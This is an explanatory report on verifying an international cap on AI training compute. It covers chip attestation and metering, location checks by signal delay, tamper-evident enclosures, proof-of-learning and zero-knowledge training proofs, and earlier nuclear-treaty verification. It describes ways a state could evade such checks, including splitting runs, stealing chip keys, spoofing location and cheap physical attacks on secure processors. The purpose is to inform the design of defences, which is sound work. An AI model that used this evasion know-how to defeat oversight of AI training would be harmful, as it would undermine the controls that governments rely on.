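A training cap limits the total computation in a run, which no single chip can report. In the worked case, each of the 25,000 chips in the misused centre contributes 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to the forbidden run, the same amount it would perform in 12 days of permitted work. All 25,000 chips could therefore send accurate reports that pass attestation throughout the run.

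The verifier also can't just add the training program to the list of approved software. Low-level software comes in a few versions whose fingerprints the manufacturer knows, but developers change training code all the time. Each change produces a new fingerprint, and the verifier can't tell what the new code does until someone reads it. Baker and colleagues list checking code that a prover may have disguised as an open problem, even when the verifier can trust the system software underneath. Both sides could instead approve a small monitoring program that rarely changes. Attestation would show that this program is running, and the program would keep track of everything else. It would need a meter, a log and a way to connect the records of thousands of chips.

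Ansari compares three designs for the meter. The cheapest uses the H100's existing counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Engineers built these counters for debugging, and they can be accessed through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against cheating. The second design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each holds an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip stops working properly unless a signed licence renews the allowance. Ten thousand circuits would take up at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The third design puts the meter in a separate guard processor inside a sealed enclosure. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where companies cooperate, and sealed processors for treaties.

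The log has to show which training run each number belongs to. For every job, it could record the model's fingerprint at the start, its fingerprint at the end and the operations in between. This would expose a state that disguises a forbidden run as three runs of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the second run starts from the model the first produced, and the third from the model the second produced, the verifier adds them up and gets 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the state altered the saved model between runs, the fingerprints would not match, and it would have to explain where the new starting model came from.

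The records also have to cover every chip in the run and count each operation once. Suppose 25,000 chips train a model but only 10,000 report, and their meters show a total of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the cap. The verifier would notice the omission only if each chip's log also recorded which other chips it exchanged data with, because those logs would list the 15,000 chips that had not reported.

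### What current chips can do

Attestation on AI chips is part of a feature called confidential computing, which runs a job in a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read. Ansari, drawing on earlier work, described it as limited to jobs on a single chip. Later, in January 2026, Nvidia presented its Vera Rubin NVL72 system as the first to extend this protection across a rack of 72 chips. A run on 25,000 chips would still span about 350 such racks.

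Fleet Intelligence is less ambitious. It tracks power, temperature, faults and how busy the chips are, but does not count the operations in a training run. It can monitor H100s but offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia says the service monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count.

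Small, well-defined jobs suit today's chips better than frontier training runs do. Scher and Thiergart suggest using confidential computing when one country tests another's model. The chip would run only code that both sides approved, and neither side would see the other's secrets. They expect minimal versions soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state.

Much less is public about Chinese AI chips. *Ascend-CC*, published by Huawei researchers in 2024, describes a design for attestation and protected computing on the company's Ascend chips. The paper doesn't establish that the chips Huawei sells support attestation, which a treaty between the United States and China would need on both sides. China is also unlikely to accept Nvidia as the verifier. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the company over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia made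 for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

### Finding a chip by its reply time

A verifier can also use the challenge to limit where the chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the signed reply arrives a time *T* after the challenge was sent, the chip can be at most *vT*/2 away, where *v* is the signal's speed and the division by two accounts for the round trip. In optical fibre, signals cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km. If several servers send challenges, the verifier can draw a circle around each, and the chip has to be where the circles overlap.

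Suppose a company says that its chips are in Singapore. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore through fibre, so a reply in 10 milliseconds would rule Hong Kong out.

A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away, the network may be congested, or the owner may have delayed the answer on purpose. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an owner can also shorten the delay with dedicated fibre and fast connections, so that a chip seems to be somewhere else. A cautious verifier would therefore assume the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, which would allow a distance of 1,500 km for the 10-millisecond reply. Unless the verifier knows exactly how long the chip takes to sign, every two milliseconds of computing also add 200 km to the circle's radius at fibre speed.

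None of this helps if someone has extracted the chip's secret key, because a computer near the verifier's server could then answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue for location checks. A state that gained control of the server could also falsify the timings directly. Chips in a crate or warehouse can't answer, so the method doesn't detect diversion on the way to the data centre.

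Even on the higher of two estimates, the checks would cost little compared with the $30 billion of chips in the worked case. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million to develop the firmware, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari gives a total of less than $1 million over several years, although both sources cite the same report by Brass and Aarne.

### Export controls as a trial

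Avellar and Grunewald argue that the United States should develop such checks for its chip exports now, partly to test methods that a future treaty could use. They describe ten methods that could be in place within about a year. They rate checking a chip's location by signal delay as highly effective and not invasive, and suggest using it as a first line of detection, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

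Three of the six methods for locating chips are rated high for effectiveness, but the two methods for checking what a customer does with the chips are rated "low" and "medium". In a trial based on export controls, verifiers would therefore learn a good deal about finding diverted chips and much less about detecting misuse. The incentives also differ, because a foreign buyer who refuses an American check can lose access to the next generation of chips, while a rival state with its own chip factories has less to lose.

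The Chip Security Act would make some of these checks compulsory. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

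The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval needed to attach the Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this one.

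The Chip Security Act may produce less attestation than its supporters hope. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the March version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose from several. Signal delay is one option, but "periodic" inspections would also count. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could move the evidence beforehand. The act also covers only chips that leave the United States, so a rival government would learn nothing from it about the chips that stay.

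Nvidia has introduced location verification before the law requires it. It first demonstrated its software as an optional tool that combines attestation data with the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the same combination of server data and signal delay. The rule reaches customers who want to stay on good terms with Nvidia, but a smuggler can leave the software off, and Nvidia will notice only if it expected data from those chips.

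### Who might break the chip

How secure attestation must be depends on who is trying to defeat it. A company that wants to exceed a domestic limit has physical access to its chips, but its engineers might report it and its government could prosecute. A criminal group mainly wants smuggled chips to appear to be still in an approved country, so stolen keys might be enough. A state has laboratories and thousands of chips to practise on, and it does not risk prosecution at home.

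Recent attacks suggest that current products would perform poorly against all three. In October 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the protected areas of commercial server processors.

- *Battering RAM*, by a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, defeated protections on Intel and AMD processors with about $50 of equipment.
- *WireTap*, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the key with which an Intel processor signs its reports. The equipment cost less than $1,000.
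- *TEE.fail*, which involved researchers from the same two universities, extracted signing keys from newer Intel and AMD systems, again for less than $1,000. The team also used stolen keys to undermine confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the processor beside them.

Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to withstand attackers with physical access. Under a treaty, the suspect has exactly that access.

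The cost would hardly deter a state. If each of the 3,125 eight-chip servers in one data centre needed $1,000 of equipment, the total would be about $3 million, compared with $750 million for the chips. A company or a criminal group could also afford the equipment, but the number of people who would have to know might stop them.

### Making tampering visible

No chip can resist tampering by a national laboratory forever, but Ansari argues that a treaty only needs tampering to leave evidence. Nuclear inspectors look for similar evidence on container seals, which don't have to be strong as long as nobody can open and replace them without leaving a trace.

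Inspectors could then examine a random sample. If the state has opened 25,000 of its 1,000,000 chips, 119 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the inspectors recognise only half of the opened chips they see, they need 239 checks for the same chance of catching one. This is far less work than guarding every chip, but it works only if tampering leaves a mark that even a skilled laboratory can't repair.

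The most developed proposal is FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees). Ammann and Dalrymple describe its main parts in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. A guard processor, which they call a "guarantee processor", sits on the data path into and out of the AI chip, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the rest of the machine. A sealed enclosure surrounds the system. If its sensors detect an intrusion, it erases the secret keys and disables the chip. The guard processor can also receive secure updates to fix weaknesses or reflect new rules.

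If the tamper protection works, an attacker who opens the enclosure would find a dead chip with no key in it. The chip would also miss its next challenge, and the verifier would ask why. The state could blame ordinary breakdowns for only a limited number of failures. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, an honest state with 1,000,000 chips would lose about 4,500 a year, so another 25,000 losses would stand out.

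The same processor could run the meter and keep the log. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it could also save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, to compare with the work the owner declared, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Ammann and Dalrymple compare the technology to the odometer, which made used cars easier to sell because buyers could see how far a car had been driven. Sellers also learned to wind odometers back, and a chip's meter could be tampered with too, so the enclosure matters as much as the meter.

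Ansari points out that the whole design depends on one guard processor, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip down. A false alarm would also destroy a working chip. If one enclosure in a thousand went off by mistake each year, the state in the worked case would lose 1,000 chips a year, worth $30 million. The designers expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

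Ammann and Dalrymple think that companies won't build the technology in time on their own, because none has the right mix of skills, money and incentives. They propose a three-year public programme costing about $30 million, which would produce a prototype and leave manufacturing to industry. They want the work to be open, so that outsiders can look for back doors. Openness would be essential for a treaty, although a rival would still have to confirm that the finished chips matched the published design. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

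### When the mathematics ages

Every signed report relies on a mathematical problem that nobody can solve quickly. Anyone who found a shortcut could work out a chip's secret key from its public one and forge reports without touching the chip. A software update can replace a broken signature method, unless the method is built into the chip's circuits. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, that owners would then have to replace the hardware. The design with thousands of scattered security circuits is an extreme example, because each circuit has a public key wired into it and can check only one kind of signature.

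Elliptic-curve signatures are widely used, but a large enough quantum computer could forge them. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST published replacements that should withstand such a computer. Chips with the elliptic-curve method wired into their hardware could not adopt these replacements.

Updates to the guard processor would help, but the processor also relies on signatures to check that each update is genuine. If an attacker can forge those signatures, the update system becomes the easiest way to compromise the processor. Designers could require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. Reports that the verifier received before a weakness became known would still be useful evidence, unless a state had found the weakness earlier and kept it secret.

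### What attestation would find in the worked case

Whether chip attestation can detect the hidden site depends on what the verifier knows about its 50,000 chips. If the state has registered them at a declared centre, the verifier can challenge them from a server placed in that centre. Chips at a hidden site 300 km away would take at least three milliseconds to reply through fibre, or two at the speed of light, while chips in the same building would need little more than the time it takes to sign. To make the hidden chips appear to be at the declared centre, the state would have to steal their keys.

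If the state never registered the chips, they would send no reports, and the verifier would again have to rely on sales records, satellites and informants. A licence requirement would slow these chips down. Ansari describes a proposal in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. At that speed, the hidden site would need 579 days to reach the cap instead of six. The requirement would not slow chips that the state had made itself without the feature, or chips whose protection it had broken.

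Today's attestation would not detect misuse of a declared centre, because the forbidden run could use genuine chips with approved software. With sealed meters and linked logs, the verifier would see the total pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the twelfth day, and the guard processors could then stop the run. To prevent this, the state would have to defeat the enclosures on thousands of chips without leaving a trace that inspectors could find. It would be easier to train in a centre full of older chips without guard processors, so those centres would still need taps, power meters and resident inspectors.

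## Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof of training could cover the older chips that attestation leaves out, because it doesn't depend on a secret key inside the chip. The prover would publish fingerprints of its training records and later prove, without revealing the records, that the run obeyed the rules. Nobody can do this yet for a large model. The idea began in 2021 with a simpler method that used very little cryptography.

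### Replaying parts of a run

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly after each batch of data, perhaps 100,000 times in a large run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers save snapshots of the weights at regular intervals and record which data they used in between. A verifier could then choose two neighbouring snapshots, repeat the training steps between them and check whether the result roughly matched the later one.

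Jia and colleagues had private disputes in mind, such as who had trained a model that somebody later stole. A thief has the finished model but not its training history, and they argued that inventing a plausible history would take at least as much computing as honest training.

Shavit adapted the method for treaties in 2023. The prover keeps a "training transcript" of the settings, the data in order and the snapshots. At first it hands over only fingerprints of the transcript. Later it opens the transcript on computers both sides trust, where the verifier replays some segments.

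A state is a more dangerous opponent than a thief because it knows the true history and, Shavit warns, may be willing to use more computing on a forgery than on the original run. It also wants to hide real training, whereas a thief wants to claim training that never happened. A state could hide training by splitting a long run, so Shavit would require the random starting weights described under monitoring, generated by a known method from a short seed. The prover could also commit to its data and settings before the run, when it can't yet know which snapshots a forged history would have to match.

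The replay check turned out to be easy to fool. The verifier has to tolerate small rounding differences when chips repeat a computation. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, used this tolerance to pass off false training histories with a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. The original method also saved work by checking only the largest changes in the weights, and an attacker could control which changes were largest. The group, which included several of the method's inventors, concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works. They saw commitments as a promising remedy.

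### What earlier zero-knowledge systems could prove

Replaying a run also requires a computer that both sides trust with the prover's secrets, but a zero-knowledge proof does not. Software turns the computation into a long list of small equations. For instance, "multiply *a* by *b* to get *c*" becomes *a* × *b* − *c* = 0. The prover fills in the secret numbers and produces a short proof that all the equations hold. The verifier can check this proof much faster than it could repeat the computation, without learning the secret numbers.

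*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reviews existing proof systems before proposing a new one. The fastest system for checking a model's answers, zkLLM, takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. VeriLoRA, which also handles models of up to 13 billion parameters, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning in which a developer trains a small add-on to a finished model. Frontier models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and training one takes millions of passes.

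Arithmetic is another problem, because AI chips use floating-point numbers and round after each operation, while proof systems work with exact whole numbers. Earlier systems therefore converted the model to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, and proved that version of the computation. The rounding differences hardly matter for a single answer, but they accumulate over thousands of training steps, and a treaty verifier wants to know what the chips actually did. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for example, guarantees that a run followed the rules only within the tolerances of this conversion.

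Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a training run takes about 5 × 10⁵ times as much computation as the training itself. Together, the 1,000,000 declared chips in the worked case could carry out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in seven hours, but at that overhead they would need almost 400 years to prove it.

### A design for large runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to avoid this cost by proving only a random sample of the work. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, nearly four times the cap in the worked case. The procedure has six steps:

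1. Commit. Before training, the prover publishes a fingerprint that fixes its data, its starting weights and a private description of the model's architecture and training procedure. It also states its limits openly, for example a total of at most 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. Test the first step. The verifier picks random items from the committed data. The prover runs one complete training step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure, which ties the paperwork to real chips.
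3. Fingerprint the work. At every later step, the chips fingerprint six intermediate results in each of the model's 126 layers. Software links each step's fingerprints to those of the step before, so that the prover can't quietly replace one afterwards.
4. Watch the network. Taps like those in the monitoring stage separately fingerprint the data that passes between servers. Without them, the prover could publish consistent records of a computation that never took place.
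5. Challenge. Before training, the verifier commits to a secret random number. Once the records are final, it reveals the number, which determines what to check. The prover couldn't have known which steps to keep honest, and the verifier can't change its choice.
6. Prove. The prover reruns the chosen steps on its own chips, starting from saved weights, and gives the results to a checking program. The program compares them with the earlier fingerprints and recalculates a sample. The verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

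The program checks the chips' actual arithmetic by splitting each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits. These are whole numbers, so a proof system can handle them and confirm that the chips rounded correctly. The check takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. The program is public and works for any model, so the two sides can inspect it together, and neither has to trust a chip maker's keys.

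A single fingerprint can represent a billion numbers because it is the top of a tree of fingerprints. Software computes a fingerprint for each small piece of the record, then for each pair of those fingerprints, and so on until one remains. To show that a particular number was in the record, the prover reveals the number to the checking program, along with about 30 fingerprints from the path to the top.

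To enforce the cap, each step's proof also includes a running total of FLOP, and no valid proof exists once the total exceeds the stated limit. A state would therefore have to do more work than it described.

| What the state hides | How the verifier would notice |
|---|---|
| A larger model | The weights' fingerprints have the wrong shape, or the declared layers don't lead to the recorded result |
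| Extra training data | Some steps use data that is missing from the committed set |
| Extra training steps | The taps count more exchanges between servers than the records contain |

If the state trained on twice as much data as it declared, half the steps would use unlisted data, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding one of those steps. If it trained on 10% more data than it declared, the verifier would need 49 checks for the same chance.

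Checking a random sample of training steps is likely to catch widespread cheating but miss a single false step. Suppose the verifier checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps. If 1% of the steps are false, the chance of missing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. But a single false step would escape 99% of the time. This matters little for a compute cap, because one step of a 10²⁵ FLOP run contributes only about 10²⁰ FLOP. A rule against training on a particular document would be much harder to enforce this way, because a single step could violate it.

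### The estimated cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verification would add about 2–10% to the cost of training.

| Component | Share of training cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips' calculations exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters, using eight H100s |
| Fingerprinting intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for improved software; a test version added 1.6–3.3% |
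| Producing proofs | About 0.3% | Estimate |
| Storing weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate for the latest 100 steps |

If all 1,000,000 chips in the worked case were training, an overhead of 2–10% would take up the capacity of 20,000 to 100,000 of them. Most of the overhead comes from making calculations repeatable, which many forms of recomputation would also require. The measured overhead rose from 1.6% to 8.2% as the training passages became four times longer, so training on very long passages could raise the overhead above 10%.

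Proving one complete training step would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours, even with sampling inside the step. The proofs seem to require little compute overall because the suggested programme for a whole run includes only ten of these, along with thousands of smaller proofs that each check a single operation.

The storage figure of 81 terabytes covers only 100 steps, with each snapshot of the weights taking 810 gigabytes. Keeping all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The prover could instead keep occasional snapshots and recreate the steps in between. If it did neither, the verifier would have to issue its challenges throughout the run, before the prover deleted the older weights.

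### Still a design

Nobody has built this system. When Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026, nobody had even produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full training step for a language model in the chips' own arithmetic. Their first target is a model with one million parameters, about 1/400,000 the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They call this work the riskiest part of their plan, and failure could force a redesign. It is one of 13 open problems they list, but they hope to have a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months.

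Another problem is that chips sometimes make errors without reporting them. A run the size of Llama's might contain 100 to 1,000 such errors, each of which could look like cheating, and a state could try to pass off cheating as hardware errors. The security analysis also assumes that the taps can be trusted, so it doesn't cover a state that has compromised one.

One of the three has since sought funding to make the method affordable. The application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), states that if the project fails, the most likely reason is that it found only secure protocols that cost too much, or cheap ones that attackers can break. This outlook is more cautious than the title of the June paper suggests.

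### What the design leaves out

The design covers only the simplest kind of large run, the initial training of a "dense" model (one that uses all its weights for every word) in one data centre. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can extend it without starting again, but it does not yet cover some methods that they describe as increasingly important for frontier models.

- Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each word. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has about a trillion parameters but uses around 32 billion at a time. The model itself chooses which ones as it runs, so the prover can't describe the whole calculation in advance. It would have to commit to every choice as well.
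- In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from the results. It produces its own training data, so there is no complete dataset to commit to before the run.
- When a run spans several data centres, different companies may control the links between them. The verifier would have to combine records from taps in several places, with different delays and clocks.
- The taps don't see traffic inside a server, so the verifier would have only the prover's own fingerprints for it. One common way of dividing work among the chips in a server also gives results that aren't exactly repeatable, and the available fixes slow the links by 64–89%.

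The gap for reinforcement learning matters most for a cap on total training compute. In the worked example, the state could prove an initial run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then use as much again on reinforcement learning, bringing the total to almost twice the limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would start with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule decides whether an answer is right and the proof can include that rule.

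Other tasks depend on people's judgements or on web pages. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that, in a standard theoretical model, no zero-knowledge method works for every computation that relies on outside answers. It also shows that such a method does exist if the outside source signs each answer. Reinforcement learning with human ratings might therefore need signed ratings, and the verifier would have to trust whoever signed them.

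### Newer work

Cryptographic proofs are getting faster, mainly for a model's answers rather than its training. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of verification researchers, recent progress has made it increasingly plausible that in the coming years, proofs of frontier models' answers could be generated in real time. Two groups at the meeting, from the University of Birmingham and Peigné-Lefebvre's institute, discussed extending proofs to the amount of computing used in training.

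Fine-tuning is the natural place to start using cryptographic proofs of training, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), because only a small add-on changes while the large model stays fixed. The November overview also describes how software can combine the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for a whole training run.

Some newer methods save work by proving less about the training. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, base their proof on how close the finished model is to an optimum rather than on every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies how a language model's finished weights score on chosen text. That might suit a customer who paid for a good model, but it wouldn't help verify a cap on training compute, because two models can have the same score even if one took far more compute to train.

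Zero-knowledge proofs may also have a smaller role in the monitoring stage. Cankaya lists them as a "tentative plan B" for checking records from network taps if the proofs mature enough to replace the sealed rooms. The taps and random sampling would stay the same.

### Why a proof can't rule out another run

A training proof covers only the run the prover submits, so the verifier also has to know what every chip was doing the rest of the time.

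A centre with 25,000 chips can perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use only 3% of its capacity. To rule out such a run, the verifier would have to account for at least 97% of the centre's capacity. If the state could spread the run across all 40 centres, the verifier would have to account for 99.92% of their combined capacity. The centres would use much of that capacity to answer customers' questions, which proofs of training don't cover, and some of it would be idle.

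Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell training automatically from other work, such as climate modelling. Until someone finds one, Shavit would exempt a share of the chips from logging, so the system's guarantee would apply only to the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes instead to exclude frontier training from a whole data centre. A model can answer each question separately, using fixed weights and fairly little computing, while every step of a training run builds on the steps before it. The proposed test checks whether a centre's work divides into separate pieces, as answering questions does. The paper argues that no centre could pass while carrying out a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to deceive the test. The test could suit centres that only run models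 for customers, but a centre carrying out permitted frontier training would also fail.

Even a perfect test of this kind works only in a building the verifier knows about, so the verifier would still have to count chips, as in the earlier stages.

### The misused centre and the hidden site

If the state submitted its forbidden run to the proof system, the running total would reach 10²⁵ FLOP on the twelfth day and the proofs would stop. The state would do better to disguise the work as three smaller runs, each with valid proofs. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues fixes the starting weights of each run but doesn't yet prove where they came from, so the state could stop the fingerprints from matching by changing a single weight between runs. To close this gap, the treaty would need Shavit's rule that new runs start from a random seed, and a proof that the state had followed it.

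The state could also submit no proof and report that the centre was idle or running inference. The verifier would then have to detect the training run with power meters and network taps. Even where proofs can catch misuse, recomputation in a sealed room could usually establish the same facts. But with a proof, the verifier's equipment never handles the state's weights or data, so a government that refused sealed rooms might still accept proofs.

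The state would publish no fingerprints from the hidden site's 50,000 chips, and no taps would monitor them, so the verifier would have nothing to challenge. Proofs could still make the finished model harder to use. If the treaty required a training proof for every model run in a declared centre, the state would have no proof for this one. But it could still run the model on the chips used to train it.

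## Earlier treaties whose verification was strengthened, or never was

Since the 1970s, several agreements on nuclear and biological weapons have begun with weak checks. In some cases, much better verification followed, usually after more than a decade and a change in politics. In others, the weak checks are still in force, or the agreement collapsed before the next stage began.

### A cap on nuclear tests

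The closest precedent for a cap on training runs is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations around the world could readily detect an explosion of that size, but it was difficult to measure how large it had been.

In the first stage, each side would use seismometers outside the other's territory. Once both had ratified the treaty, they would also exchange the locations and sizes of some past tests and details of the rock at their test sites. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that everyone agreed this exchange was essential. But the US Senate did not ratify the treaty, and from 1976 both sides observed the limit without exchanging the data.

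American officials said their yield estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. On a logarithmic scale, that is a standard error of ln 2 ÷ 1.96, or about 0.35. A state that tested at 200 kilotons would therefore have a 21% chance of a reading below the 150-kiloton limit. An honest state testing at exactly 150 would get a reading above the limit half the time. With an error factor of 1.3, the chance of a 200-kiloton test producing a reading below the limit would fall to less than 2%.

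The estimates were also too high on average. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain that hot rock deep under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimates the size of explosions elsewhere. It put an 80-kiloton test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific panel accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction, but chose one about half as large as the data suggested to avoid missing violations. Legal tests near the limit then appeared to exceed it, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

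Poor measurements supported the charges of cheating, the charges helped block ratification, and until ratification the Soviet Union did not have to supply the data that would have improved the measurements. The data exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

Accounts differ on why the Threshold Test Ban Treaty went unratified for so long. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990), successive administrations thought distant seismometers inadequate, so the Senate withheld its consent. Van der Vink and Paine blame politics. They say that President Carter set the treaty aside to seek a complete test ban, and that officials under Reagan and Bush then demanded better verification partly to put off a complete ban. Their account is not neutral, since Paine worked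 for an environmental group that favoured a ban, but it quotes a senior Pentagon official who said much the same about colleagues' motives soon after leaving office in 1988. Officials can demand stronger verification to avoid an agreement as well as to improve one.

### The joint experiment

Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was far more open to inspection than earlier Soviet leaders. In 1986 Reagan offered to negotiate further limits on nuclear testing if the two sides first solved the verification problem. At their December 1987 summit, the two leaders agreed that each country would measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* attributes the experiment to the thaw that followed Gorbachev's rise.

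The Americans wanted to show that a method called CORRTEX worked. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The first trial took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. That day the White House called the method effective and unintrusive, in another statement held by the Reagan Library.

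In the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while the Soviet seismometers that American officials had called unreliable measured 140. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded the same year that CORRTEX was not significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismology. The experiment probably mattered as much politically as scientifically, because it brought each side's weapons scientists to the other's test site and gave both governments a reason to call the problem solved.

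The two presidents signed a new verification protocol on 1 June 1990, and Bush sent it to the Senate on 28 June (George H.W. Bush Library, 1990). It came into force with the treaty on 11 December. Inspectors could visit any test above 35 kilotons and take CORRTEX measurements of any above 50. Because these trigger levels were well below the cap, a state hiding a 300-kiloton test had to make it look like a 35-kiloton one. The Senate committee heard that this would take an enormous underground cavity that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take years to dig. The protocol also required devices that kept the measuring equipment from picking up other secrets, an early version of the compromise that AI monitoring needs.

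With better data, the committee could rule out any major Soviet violation, but it could not tell whether the Soviet Union had always complied or had slightly exceeded the limit a few times.

When the treaty came into force, there was little left to verify. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier, on 24 October 1990. Under the new rules, Soviet inspectors monitored two American tests, and American inspectors monitored no Soviet ones. The two countries had carried out about 500 tests during the 14 years of weak verification.

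The treaty's cap did not apply until 1976, and both sides used the interval to test large new warheads. The American ones were two to seven times over the coming limit. Developers who knew that a cap on training would begin in two years would have a similar reason to hurry.

### From satellites to inspectors, and back

The SALT I agreements of 1972 set the first limits on long-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union verified compliance by using satellites to count each other's missile launchers. The Soviet Union rejected inspections because it feared espionage, as Baker recounts. The agreements did not provide for stronger verification later.

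Inspectors arrived 16 years later, in 1988, under the INF Treaty. Reagan and Gorbachev had signed it in December 1987 to abolish all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Most of the work was counting and measuring, but inspectors also needed a new instrument because the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. Experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons from their warheads, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. In 1991 the START I treaty extended inspections to long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher.

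Verification did not keep improving. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no checks of its own and relied on those of START I, which expired in 2009. New START restored inspections in 2011 in a simpler form. It dropped the permanent monitoring of missile factories, which had been expensive and achieved little. But it kept an exchange of missile-test data because some senators insisted on it, although the chief American negotiator thought the exchange unnecessary.

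New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. That left the United States and Russia with no limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

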